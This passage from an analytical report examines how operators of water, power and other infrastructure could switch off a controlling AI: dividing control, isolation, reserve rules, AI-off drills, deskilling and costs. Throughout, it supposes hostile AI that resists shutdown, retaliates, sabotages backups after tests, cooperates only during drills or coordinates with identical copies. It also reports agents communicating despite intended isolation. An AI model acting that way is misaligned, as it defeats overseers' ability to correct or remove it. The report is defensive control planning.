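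The fourth way is to limit what each AI may command, how much it may change and how fast. The company might let the AI adjust pump speeds but not open drain valves, and let it change a speed by at most 5% every ten minutes. Slower changes give people time to react. An AI that could switch off 1,000 MW of batteries at once might disturb a whole grid before anybody noticed. At 50 MW a minute, this would take 20 minutes, and staff could disconnect the AI well before it finished. A simple controller that the AI cannot tamper with has to enforce these limits. It also has to limit the total change, because small steps add up.

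| Division | Effect on withdrawal loss (W) | Effect on retaliatory damage (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Lowers it if vital systems can run disconnected | Lowers it, because the AI can reach less equipment |
| Region | Lowers it if staff can switch off one region at a time | Lowers it unless the AIs in different regions act together |
| Authority | Little effect | Lowers it, because each command can do less damage |
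| Supplier or model | Lowers it if the other models can stay on | Lowers it unless the models act together |

Dividing by region can achieve less than it seems to. In the earlier illustration without a fallback, W was $960 million and the expected retaliation was $500 million. With five equal regions, those figures would fall to $192 million and $100 million per region, so switching off one region's AI would be worthwhile only if leaving it on would cause more than $292 million in harm. But one region's AI would presumably also do only about a fifth of the harm, so the decision would be the same.

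The decision changes if neighbouring regions can help, as nearby hospitals did during the ransomware attacks. If they replaced half of what the region lost, W would fall to $96 million and the bar would fall by about a third, to $196 million. Staff could also learn from the first shutdown before attempting the next.

### How large can one part be?

Electricity grid operators already limit how much depends on any one part by keeping enough spare power ready to cover the sudden loss of the largest single source. NERC's *BAL-002-2 Reliability Standard*, an earlier version of the North American rule, requires a reserve at least as large as the "most severe single contingency". ps-wiki's *Most Severe Single Contingency* defines this as the single event that would remove the most megawatts.

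For a service that uses several AI models, the equivalent rule is

largest share × (1 − fallback coverage) ≤ 1 − minimum service

In this example with invented figures, a service must stay at 80% or above, and its fallback can cover half of any loss. One model may therefore carry at most 40% of the service (0.2 ÷ 0.5). Losing that model would remove 40% of the service, and the fallback would restore 20%, leaving 80%. The limit would be 20% with no fallback and 80% with one that covers three quarters of the loss.

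If two models can fail or act together, the company has to add their shares. Models that carry 30% and 25% of a service each pass the test separately, but together they carry 55%, and losing both would bring the service down to 72.5%.

Great Britain's grid failed a test of this kind on 9 August 2019. National Grid ESO, which then ran the grid, was holding 1,000 MW of automatic backup power, enough to cover the loss of the single biggest generator (National Grid ESO, 2020). Lightning struck a transmission line, and within seconds the Hornsea offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 MW and the Little Barford gas power station lost 244 MW. Those two losses came to 981 MW, just within the reserve. But smaller local generators also disconnected, raising the total to 1,131 MW, and the falling frequency then disconnected another 350 MW of local generation, according to National Grid ESO's technical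 report. Little Barford later lost more output, bringing the two large generators' combined loss to 1,378 MW. More than one million consumers lost power or suffered disruption, according to the energy regulator Ofgem's *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage*.

The two generators had different owners and used different technology, so planners had little reason to expect them to fail together. An operator adding up AI shares has the same problem, because it may not find out which models fail together until it happens.

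The rule also leaves little room for ordinary mistakes. By 2026, the largest single source on the British grid was 1,400 MW. On 23 June that year, demand exceeded the forecast by more than 1,500 MW in the late afternoon, according to Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), a post on an energy commentator's blog. That error was larger than the reserve the rule required. A company that let one model carry the full 40% would have no reserve left to cover a pump that was already broken when it switched the model off.

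Finally, the 40% limit applies only to W. An AI that handles 5% of a company's pumping could do far more than 5% of the damage if it had the password to every site, so the company needs a separate limit for R, based on everything the AI can command.

### Running vital systems in isolation

CI Fortify, an Australian programme for protecting critical infrastructure, gives the most detailed official advice on dividing networks. It covers isolation, which means disconnecting vital control systems from all other networks while they keep delivering the service. The agencies involved were concerned with state-sponsored hackers and criminals, but much of the advice also applies to removing an AI.

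The programme began with *CI Fortify*, which the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, published in October 2025. Its targets are for operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely and quickly. The US version's target is safe isolated operation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. It is not binding regulation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026).

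If a plant's AI runs in a supplier's data centre, isolating the plant also cuts off the AI. A plant that can run in isolation for three months can therefore do without that AI for three months. But if the AI runs on a computer at the plant, isolation would leave it connected to the pumps, and staff would still have to remove it.

The second target matters most when an AI has prepared to retaliate. The Directorate wants operators to be able to rebuild after malicious actions, whether these happen before isolation or start after it. Such actions would include planting software. Operators should keep tested offline backups and spare equipment. The backups would help against a hostile AI only if it had never been able to alter them.

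In July 2026 the Directorate, CISA and other partners published more practical advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify — Advice for isolating vital systems*. It sets out six steps:

1. Identify the minimum set of systems and networks that the critical service needs.
2. Identify critical customers, such as military sites and other essential services, and set a delivery target for them, for example in megawatts or gallons a day.
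3. Group systems and networks by how critical they are and how far the operator can trust them.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access and cloud services, and find places to cut them.
5. Build the separation and the isolation points.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

The second step adds a minimum level of service, which the nine agencies' advice on AI lacked. A waterworks could decide that it must always deliver enough water for hospitals and drinking, then work out how many pumps that takes and which of them the AI controls. Step four would also help it find any shadow AI connected to the vital systems.

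The agencies recommend isolating in stages and give the example of a fictional electricity transmission company, which first blocks remote workers from its OT, then blocks remote access from its own premises. Next it cuts all connections between OT and other systems, then the less important links to other companies' OT. Finally, it isolates its vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage.

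Gradual isolation suits a company watching a threat grow outside its network, because each stage interrupts more of its business. It is riskier when the threat is an AI already connected to the equipment. The first two stages would remove some of the staff's access but leave the AI connected, and the AI might notice. A company that suspects its AI should probably cut the AI's connection before dealing with anyone else's.

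#### Separation and isolation

The agencies distinguish physical separation from isolation. Two networks are physically separate if they share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers. Isolation is the ability to disconnect the vital network and keep working. A waterworks could have a completely separate pump network but still depend on a demand forecast that somebody brings over from the business network each morning. Without another way to plan pumping, it could not operate in isolation for long.

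Hidden dependencies often cause trouble during isolation. Operational technology may use the business network's login service, clock, storage or backups, and staff may discover this only when they cut the connection. The agencies therefore warn that testing the isolation of one vital system at a time may not reveal everything the systems share. They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan.

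The agencies accept that organisations that rely on internet-facing services or have widely scattered sites may not be able to physically isolate every site completely. *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), from WaterISAC, an information-sharing group for water utilities, applies this to many of the group's members. For example, a utility with 50 pumping stations may have to send commands over a telephone company's network. The agencies tell such operators to treat the network as potentially hostile, encrypt everything they send over it and plan for losing it. Encryption would stop an AI that controlled the telephone network from forging commands to the pumps, but the AI could still cut the connection.

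Many companies use software settings to divide one physical network into several virtual ones. This is cheaper than laying new cables, but the agencies call such controls "minimally effective" and accept them only as a temporary measure. An AI that could change the settings could remove the division.

Isolation has risks of its own. Systems miss security updates, outside experts can see less of what is happening, and staff carry files in on memory sticks that may be infected. A data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, can allow some information out without opening a way back in. The Directorate expected that operators might struggle at first to achieve complete isolation, depending on their networks, business processes and staff numbers.

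### When separate companies fail together

Separate organisations can fail together when they share a supplier, as CrowdStrike's customers did on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' computers, sent out a faulty configuration file that called for a 21st input when the software supplied only 20. Windows computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing input, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The product contains AI, but the faulty file was not part of the AI.

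CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file 78 minutes later, according to the timestamps in its *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). By then the file had affected 8.5 million computers, or less than 1% of all Windows machines, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

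That small share of computers did much important work. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion. The failure hit 125 of them, including all six airlines. Healthcare and banking companies bore 57% of the loss but earned 20% of the group's revenue, while manufacturers lost very little. The total is approximate because Parametrix, which sells insurance services, made the estimate within a week.

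The airlines counted as one compartment because one supplier could change software at all of them at once, even though they competed with one another and had separate owners and staff. A regulator who checked each airline individually might have found nothing alarming.

CrowdStrike has since started releasing updates in stages, sending each new file to a small group of computers first and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. Customers also have more control over when and where they receive it. If the first group had been 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Operators could introduce new versions of an AI in the same way. This would catch obvious faults, but a hostile AI could behave well until it was running everywhere.

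Control of solar power in Europe is similarly concentrated. Thousands of people and companies own the panels, but the inverters come from a few suppliers, who can often update them over the internet. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, have remote access to 168 gigawatts (GW) of European solar capacity, according to ESMC's *Restrict remote access of PV inverters from high-risk vendors*, which cites a report by the consultancy DNV. An attack on just 3 GW could have "significant implications" for Europe's grid, according to the same DNV report, as described in PV Tech's *ESMC calls for restriction of remote access to PV inverters from China*.

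The 168 GW is 56 times as much as that, although the panels would never all produce full power at once. ESMC also represents European manufacturers, who would benefit from restrictions on their Chinese competitors, and having access is not evidence that either company would misuse it. But a hacker or an AI that took over a supplier's update system could reach far more capacity than any single power station provides. SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* describes one remedy, which is to allow control of large groups of small solar systems only from regions with security equivalent to the EU's. This would limit who can send commands, but a trusted European supplier with the same reach could still shut down the same capacity by mistake.

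### Identical copies

Putting a copy of the same AI model in each region links the compartments in a less visible way. Because the copies have the same training, they share all their mistakes, while Knight and Leveson's separately written programs shared only some. If one copy handles an unusual situation badly, all of them could. For example, if a heatwave led the copy in one city to run its reservoir too low, the copies in four other hot cities might do the same that afternoon.

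Copies that resisted shutdown might be able to act together without communicating. If each saw the same news report that the government had begun switching off the model, each could reach the same conclusion about what to do. This is speculation, but a plan that relies on the copies behaving independently would need evidence that they do.

Operators also cannot assume that copies will stay out of contact. According to the evaluation organisation METR, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another communicated anyway in July 2026.

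Companies should therefore add up everything that copies of one model can control. Suppose the same model ran batteries in 20 districts, and each copy could switch off 100 MW at once. Britain's 1,400 MW reserve could easily cover the loss of one district's batteries, but not the 2,000 MW lost if all 20 copies switched off together. Lowering the limit to 60 MW per copy would reduce the total to 1,200 MW, which is within the reserve.

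Identical copies also weaken the benefit for W. If staff discover that the copy in one city has been deceiving them, they will probably want to switch off the other four as well, and no neighbouring city will be able to help. Using a second supplier's model in some cities would keep those cities running, provided the two models don't share the fault.

### What division gives up

A single AI that monitors a whole country can do things that separate ones can't, such as sending wind power from a stormy north to a calm south, or filling reservoirs in one region before a drought reaches another.

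Grid reserves show how valuable pooling can be. The North American rules let neighbouring grids form a group and size their reserve for the largest single loss in the group. Five regions whose largest power stations each produce 1,000 MW would need 5,000 MW of reserve in total if they worked alone, but only 1,000 MW as a group, as long as the lines between them could carry it. Separate AIs could keep some of this benefit by exchanging a few agreed figures, such as each region's spare power for the next hour, through a channel that carries nothing else.

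Using several suppliers also costs more than using one, because staff have to learn and maintain each system, and the company may have to use a weaker model in some places. It would probably also have to shut down a model more often. If each model had a 2% chance a year of needing to be shut down, and the chances were independent, a company with three models would have about a 6% chance of having to shut down at least one, compared with 2% for a company with one model. The company with three would have more shutdowns, but each would be small enough for its fallback to handle.

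Owners of power stations have met a similar trade-off. North American security rules that the industry was considering in 2012 set stricter requirements for plants of 1,500 MW or more. Owners could avoid these by dividing a plant's control systems so that no single one could cause a reliability problem within 15 minutes. In *Thoughts on NERC CIP v5 Unit Splits* (2012), the security consultant Dale Peterson warned that they would be exchanging an expensive but predictable process for a much more open-ended analysis of their control systems. An owner has to find everything the two halves of the plant still share. A company dividing up its AI would have to do the same work, and repeat it whenever a supplier changed the software.

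## Does practising with the AI switched off show that the fallback works?

A company that has divided up its AI, trained crews and installed simple controllers still doesn't know whether it can manage without the AI. It can test this with an AI-off drill, a planned exercise in which staff actually disconnect the AI and have to keep the service going. A successful drill shows that the fallback worked that day, but whether it would work on another day depends on how often the company repeats the drill and how closely it resembles a real shutdown.

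Most operators can offer only weaker evidence. Staff of the US federal energy regulator asked eight grid organisations whether they could restart the grid after a blackout without their supervisory computers. All eight said they could, though more slowly (FERC, 2017). They would send people to the substations, and the first generators they planned to start did not need those computers. But the regulator based this finding on documents, site visits and discussions, and it chose organisations with significant responsibilities, some of which had been through blackouts or hurricanes. The regulator recommended that the industry practise restarting without the computers.

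Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if an AI replaced a manual process that the firm then closed down or let decay. Shelby advises firms to test their fallbacks by using them.

### How often is an idle backup broken?

A backup pump can seize up without anyone noticing, because nobody is using it. Suppose hidden faults arise at random at a rate of λ a year, and staff test the pump every T years and repair whatever they find. The chance of a fault between two tests is about λT. On average the fault appears halfway between them, so the pump stays broken for half the interval, and

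share of time broken ≈ λT ÷ 2

At 0.2 faults a year, the pump is broken about 10% of the time if it is tested yearly and about 2.5% if it is tested quarterly. The approximation is accurate only when λT is small. It gives 50% for a test every five years, but the true figure is about 37%.

These percentages affect the expected withdrawal loss (W). In the earlier illustration, W was $224 million with a working fallback and $960 million without one. If the fallback is broken 10% of the time, the expected W is $298 million. Quarterly tests would lower it to $242 million.

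Most fallbacks need several things to work at once. Running a pumping station by hand might require ten of them, including a pump, a pressure gauge, a radio and a van with fuel in it. If each develops a fault once every five years on average, at least one will be broken about a fifth of the time with quarterly tests, and more than half the time with yearly tests.

The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault. At some US military bases, the required monthly generator tests ran the engine for only a few minutes and did not fully disconnect the building from the grid (Gest, 2025, *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness*). Such a test shows that the engine starts, but not which parts of the building it can power.

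Suppose half of a generator's hidden faults are in the engine and half are in the wiring. With a monthly engine test and one full disconnection a year, the system is broken about 5.4% of the time. Testing the engine every day would reduce this only to 5.0%, because wiring faults would still go unnoticed until the yearly disconnection. Keeping the monthly engine test and adding a second full disconnection each year would reduce it to 2.9%.

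### Cutting the power to military bases

The US military has tested its fallbacks by cutting off its own electricity, in exercises that MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, began in 2018. The laboratory has disconnected 33 bases from the grid for up to 15 hours at a time, with limited warning to the more than 800,000 people affected, according to MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases*. Federal law now requires each military department to hold at least five such exercises a year until 2032.

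A lot of equipment failed during the exercises. When Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey lost power in November 2020, generators started at some buildings but not at others (Stapleton, 2020, *JB McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst Pulls the Plug*). The U.S. Army's *Cutting the Cord to Test Energy Resilience* reports that critical systems at some bases failed to start or failed within an hour. Old batteries ran down before the generators could take over. Some staff had wrongly assumed that a generator would power their whole building.

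Other failures came from hidden dependencies. Air conditioning was often missing from the emergency circuits, so computer rooms overheated and the computers shut down even though they had power. MIT News also reports a failure that seems hard to predict from a wiring diagram, in which water pressure dropped when a switch reset, setting off a fire-suppression system that covered a hangar in foam.

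People were a dependency too. Childcare centres without backup power had to close, so soldiers left their posts to collect their children. FEMP's *Resilience Results and Metrics* (2025), a set of slides from a US government energy programme, lists other common problems, including untested refuelling plans and reliance on one person to operate or repair the infrastructure. A waterworks might similarly discover that the only engineer who remembers how to schedule the pumps is away.

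Many of these faults were easy to fix once staff knew about them, and some bases have done very well. Fort Knox, which had a ten-day outage in 2009, restored all its power within seven minutes of disconnection, according to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank.

A basic power cut involves no attacker, and it removes electricity rather than an AI. But the exercises are still good evidence about W, because many other systems could also come to rely on an AI without anyone recording it.

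### What can staff test without disconnecting anything?

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imagined emergency. This interrupts nobody's service and can reveal confusion over who makes which decision, but it won't find a flat battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2019) reported that Robert McMahon, then an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress that the military could do endless tabletop exercises, but "when you actually pull the plug, the question is, what actually goes on". He said that senior leaders, himself included, had not appreciated how far events would differ from their expectations.

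GridEx, North America's largest grid security exercise, is a much bigger simulation. The eighth took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, followed by a tabletop exercise for executives. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023 (American Public Power Association, 2025). Participants stay at their own workplaces, receive reports of simulated attacks and practise their responses (SANS Institute), while the real grid keeps running normally.

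Utility Dive reported that GridEx found utilities reluctant to stop drones flying over their equipment, because US law treats drones like any other aircraft. Cutting the power to a substation would not have revealed this legal problem. A tabletop exercise before an AI-off drill could similarly establish who may order the shutdown, whether the supplier's contract allows it and who warns the hospitals.

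Software companies can test real failures more easily. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off some of its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to fix any problems. Because any server may go down on any day, engineers have to design services that can survive losing one. A waterworks could do something similar by cutting its AI's connection for ten minutes at random times and checking that the simple controller takes over. But a waterworks has fewer spares than Netflix, which has many interchangeable servers, and a failed test could do more harm than interrupting a film.

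Short tests also miss anything that takes hours to go wrong. Hospitals get some practice when they take their electronic records offline for maintenance, but they usually choose a quiet night. Coping then doesn't show whether the same staff could manage on paper through a busy Monday, or for the weeks a ransomware attack can last.

### Do people lose the skill?

An AI-off drill also tests whether people can still do the work. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

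The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The odds of finding one were still 31% lower after adjustment for other factors, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, The Hospitalist reported, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the change. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The doctors still performed an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the second period, so if the loss was real, occasional practice did not prevent it.

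A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial amounts to a long AI-off drill for a single task. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

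| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results without it were about the same as at the start. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage.

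This is reassuring, but the trial was small. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final stage. The AI also gave the experienced doctors no measurable help, so they may never have come to rely on it. And because Pedersen and colleagues averaged results over the whole final stage, they could have missed a dip in the first few weeks, which matter most to an operator that has just switched off its AI.

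Neither study tested whether practice restores a lost skill. The Norwegian results would fit either a quick recovery or no loss. In both studies the AI only advised, and doctors held the camera and studied the screen throughout. An engineer who has watched a closed-loop AI run the pumps for five years has had far less practice than those doctors, and may have lost more skill.

Research on pilots gives some idea of what to practise. In 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A drill at a waterworks should therefore have staff plan a day's pumping and diagnose a false reading, as well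 as turn the valves.

### Designing an AI-off drill

Planners first have to choose how much of the AI to disconnect. The Australian Signals Directorate's warning about testing only some vital systems applies here, because staff who leave the AI forecasting demand during an exercise will not find out whether they can manage without the forecast. A sensible programme starts with one pumping station and works up to switching off every use of the AI at once.

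Staff also have to check that the AI is really disconnected. When networks are isolated from each other, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends regular automatic tests of whether one can still reach the other, with an alert if it can. The same test would reveal a forgotten connection between the AI and the pumps.

Timing affects how demanding the drill is. The US Air Force disconnects whole bases for 12 hours at times of peak electricity demand, and gives the date only to those who need it. Fort McCoy in Wisconsin held its exercise when little training was going on, which probably made it easier, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. A waterworks could tell hospitals which fortnight to prepare for without telling its crews the day. It should also keep the date out of any calendar or email account that the AI can read.

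No single length of drill tests everything, so an operator could combine several. For a waterworks, a reasonable starting point might be:

| Drill | Frequency | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, one station, at random | Weekly | Check that the simple controller takes over |
| 12 hours, whole city, at high demand | Quarterly | Find dead equipment and hidden dependencies |
| One week, whole city | Yearly | Test shift changes, supplies and skill |

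Even a week is short compared with the three months of isolated operation that Australia's CI Fortify programme asks for. A drill by one company may also go better than a real emergency would, because the company can borrow people and fuel from its neighbours. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that operators would compete for suppliers, fuel, chemicals and specialists in a regional crisis. Neighbouring companies would need to hold some drills together to find out whether their plans rely on the same tanker.

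#### Protecting customers

A drill can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. In April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear plant were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The test was hours late, the night shift had not prepared for it, and the reactor was at much lower power than planned. The staff went ahead anyway, and the reactor exploded.

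Operators should therefore write a stopping rule before the drill and give one person the authority to apply it. In the earlier example, a town used 500 cubic metres of water an hour and crews needed four hours to restart its pumps by hand, so the drill should end while the reservoir still holds at least 2,000 cubic metres above the danger level. Stopping at 3,000 would leave two hours to spare. If conditions differ from the plan before the drill begins, staff should postpone it.

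Stopping a drill early usually means reconnecting the AI, which would not be an option if the AI were dangerous. The operator should therefore record an early stop as a failure of the fallback, even if no customer noticed anything.

The military exercises suggest that careful planning can keep the risk low. Gest reports a spotless safety record for the Army-led programme, which spends months preparing each exercise. But an army can order soldiers to go a day without power more easily than a city can order its residents to. MIT News says that large exercises might not be feasible for the public, though smaller ones could cover areas important to public safety. Operators of AI have an advantage because a waterworks, for example, can switch off its AI and still deliver water if the fallback works.

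#### Using the results

The most useful measurements are how long staff take to regain control and how much of the service they can then provide, especially to critical customers. These can replace the guesses in the estimate of W. The earlier illustration assumed that a fallback would restore 80% of the service after two hours. If a drill showed that it restored only 70% after three hours, W would rise from $224 million to $330 million.

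One successful drill does not show that the fallback is reliable. Even a fallback that fails one time in seven has about a 5% chance of passing 20 drills in a row. Staff should repeat the drill after any major change to the AI or its equipment, because the old result may no longer apply.

### What can a drill with a cooperative AI show?

An AI that lets people switch it off for a drill might not do so when they mean it, because it could recognise the drill and behave well for it. An uneventful drill is therefore weak evidence about retaliatory damage (R), and an operator should not lower its estimate of R just because the AI has cooperated in 20 drills.

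A hostile AI would also make the formula λT ÷ 2 unreliable, because the formula assumes that faults arise at random. If an AI sabotaged the backup the day after a yearly test, the backup would be broken for almost the whole year, instead of 10% of it. More frequent tests at unpredictable times would shorten that period, but keeping the backup out of the AI's reach would be better.

Drills can include people working against the staff. Some of the military exercises combine the power cut with a simulated cyberattack on control systems, and DARPA's mock attackers tripped breakers that the operators had just closed. At a waterworks, a team playing the AI could show false tank levels or lock staff out of their accounts. This would test the staff against tricks that people have thought of, but a capable AI might find others.

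The objection is much weaker against W. If crews can keep the water running for a week without the AI, they have shown that they didn't need it that week, whatever the AI intended.

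## What do fallbacks cost, and who pays?

An operator pays for a fallback every year and may never need it. The cost includes equipment, staff, drills and the savings the operator gives up by limiting what the AI is allowed to do.

### Adding up the cost

The best figures on equipment costs are for microgrids. *Phase I Microgrid Cost Study* (Giraldez, Flores-Espino and colleagues, 2018) collected the costs of 80 American microgrids for the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL).

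| Type of microgrid | Average cost per megawatt (MW) |
|---|---|
| Community | $2.1 million |
| Utility | $2.5 million |
| Campus or institution | $3.3 million |
| Commercial or industrial | $4.1 million |

Community projects often reused standby generators, which may help explain why they cost the least. The electronic controller that runs a microgrid averaged $155,000 per MW, a small part of the total. The figures are old, but the U.S. Department of Energy's *Microgrid Overview* (2024) still based its rule of thumb of $2–5 million per MW on the same study.

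At the community price, a town that normally uses 10 MW would pay $21 million for a microgrid that supplies everything, or $4.2 million for one that supplies only the 2 MW needed by its hospital, water pumps and other vital services. Connecting the microgrid to a neighbour's would cost another $480 to $1,350 per kilowatt, according to Massachusetts state guidance. For a 2 MW connection, that is about $1 million to $2.7 million, excluding wiring.

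Staff can cost more than equipment. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people if each works 44 weeks a year after holidays, sickness and training. At an assumed $100,000 each, that is $500,000 a year, or $25 million a year for a utility with one such post at each of 50 pumping stations. The utility would pay far less if its maintenance crews could also run the pumps, because it would employ most of them anyway.

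Drills are cheaper. The programme suggested earlier for a waterworks would switch off the AI across the whole city for 216 hours a year, or about 2.5% of the time. If the AI saved $4 million a year, the waterworks would lose about $100,000 of that. Paying 100 extra staff $50 an hour each during the drills would cost about $1.1 million.

Limiting the AI costs the extra money it could have saved without the limits. In 2018 Google's AI company DeepMind reported that software directly controlling the cooling in Google's data centres had cut the energy used for cooling by about 30% on average. DeepMind had restricted the software for safety, accepting that this might reduce the savings. The figure is the company's own, and other plants may have less to gain. If an unrestricted AI could save a waterworks $4 million a year and the limits reduced that by a quarter, they would cost the waterworks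 $1 million a year.

A large operator's annual bill might look like this, with invented figures apart from the microgrid price:

| Part | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 100 MW of local generation at $2.1 million per MW, spread over 20 years | $10.5m |
| Staff | 30 posts with five people each | $15.0m |
| Drills | Overtime, fuel and planning | $1.5m |
| Lost efficiency | Savings forgone because of limits on the AI | $3.0m |
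| Total | | $30.0m |

### When does a fallback pay for itself?

A fallback pays for itself if the yearly chance of needing it is higher than

annual cost ÷ loss avoided per event

In the earlier illustration, a fallback reduced the withdrawal loss (W) of a two-day shutdown from $960 million to $224 million, which saves $736 million. If the fallback costs $30 million a year, it breaks even when the yearly chance of such a shutdown is 30 ÷ 736, or about 4%, which is about one shutdown every 25 years.

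The break-even chance depends on how the fallback is financed and how reliable it is. If the operator borrowed the money for the equipment at 5% interest, the annual cost would rise to about $36 million and the break-even chance to about 5%. If the fallback cost $30 million but was broken a tenth of the time, the break-even chance would be 4.5%.

The operator should count every event in which the fallback would help. Suppose the yearly chance of losing the AI for two days is 2% from a cyberattack, 2% from the supplier's failure, 1% from a faulty update and 0.2% from dangerous behaviour by the AI itself. The fallback would then avoid average losses of about $38 million a year. Excluding dangerous behaviour by the AI lowers that to about $37 million, so an operator who thought such behaviour was impossible should still buy the fallback.

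A fallback prevents much smaller losses in shorter failures. In a three-hour outage, a fallback that takes two hours to start avoids only $16 million in losses, so it would justify its cost only if there were about two such outages a year. If it started within ten minutes, it would avoid about $45 million. Starting quickly therefore matters more to an operator worried about ordinary outages than to one preparing for a long shutdown.

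The rule also needs care when people can choose whether to switch the AI off. In the illustration, people with no fallback would leave an AI running if its expected harm was $1 billion. With a fallback, they would switch it off and expect to lose $724 million, including losses from possible retaliation. The fallback therefore saves $276 million, and on that basis alone it would pay for itself if such a case had an 11% chance of arising each year. It saves the full $736 million only if the AI is so dangerous that people would have switched it off even without a fallback, or if something else forces the shutdown.

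Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often people will need to switch off a dangerous AI. Similarly, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, warned that it was nearly impossible to accurately determine the chance that attacks on the satellite navigation system GPS would succeed, according to Breaking Defense. The break-even figure makes the judgement easier, because an operator only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 4%.

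### Keeping some of the old radio beacons

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has kept part of an old navigation system as a backup for GPS. Pilots used to navigate mainly with ground radio beacons called VORs. The FAA had nearly 1,000 of them. More than 95% were past their economic service life, and replacing them would have cost $1 billion, according to Flying, an aviation magazine.

The FAA's *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016) set out the service that had to remain available without GPS, and the agency then looked for the fewest beacons that could provide it. Pilots who lose GPS over the contiguous United States should be able to fly from beacon to beacon at 5,000 feet or more above the ground, and should be within 100 nautical miles (185 km) of an airport where they can land without GPS or radar. The FAA also kept beacons that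 the military needed and most of those in the western mountains.

Fewer beacons can provide this coverage because the FAA extended the official range of many of them from 40 to 70 nautical miles at 5,000 feet. Each of those beacons now covers about three times the area, and aircraft need no new equipment to use the longer range, according to the FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025).

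Users helped decide how many beacons to keep. The FAA first proposed removing about 500, but reduced this to 308 after lobbying by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, according to the association's *FAA begins decommissioning VORs*. The number of airports in the backup plan rose from 145 to 189.

By July 2025 the FAA had removed 200 beacons and planned to keep 594. The following April, Lawrence (2026) reported in *FAA Navigation Programs Update* that 215 had been removed. She said the removal programme would close in July because of funding constraints and the agency's priorities, and that the FAA would keep more beacons than planned. Flying's figures imply that replacing a beacon costs roughly $1 million, so removing 215 avoided about $215 million in replacement costs, less the cost of removing them. This is only a rough estimate of the savings, since the FAA might never have replaced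 them all.

The remaining beacons are becoming hard to maintain. Lawrence reported that most of the FAA's ground navigation equipment was more than 30 years old, and that the agency had no contract to buy new VORs. Its options included taking parts from some beacons to repair others. Replacing more than 700 beacons would cost over $700 million by the same rough estimate. The FAA had decided what the backup should do but had not secured the money to maintain it.

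Aircraft owners share the cost. Airlines must equip their aircraft with a navigation system that works without GPS, though many private aircraft don't need one. The FAA also urges pilots to practise using the beacons, and tells them not to load the beacon approach into their GPS, since they would then be practising with the system that is supposed to have failed.

### Closing Loran

In 2010 the United States closed Loran-C, another system that could have served as a backup for GPS. It dated from 1957 and used radio pulses from stations on land. A receiver on a ship worked out the ship's position from small differences in when the pulses arrived.

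The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) endorsed Loran-C as a backup for GPS about a year before removing the system's funding, according to Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009). An assessment team had unanimously recommended upgrading the system to a version called eLoran and keeping that for 20 years, as quoted in Panbo's *eLoran, dead on arrival?*. The government had already spent $160 million over ten years partly modernising the system, according to Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup*.

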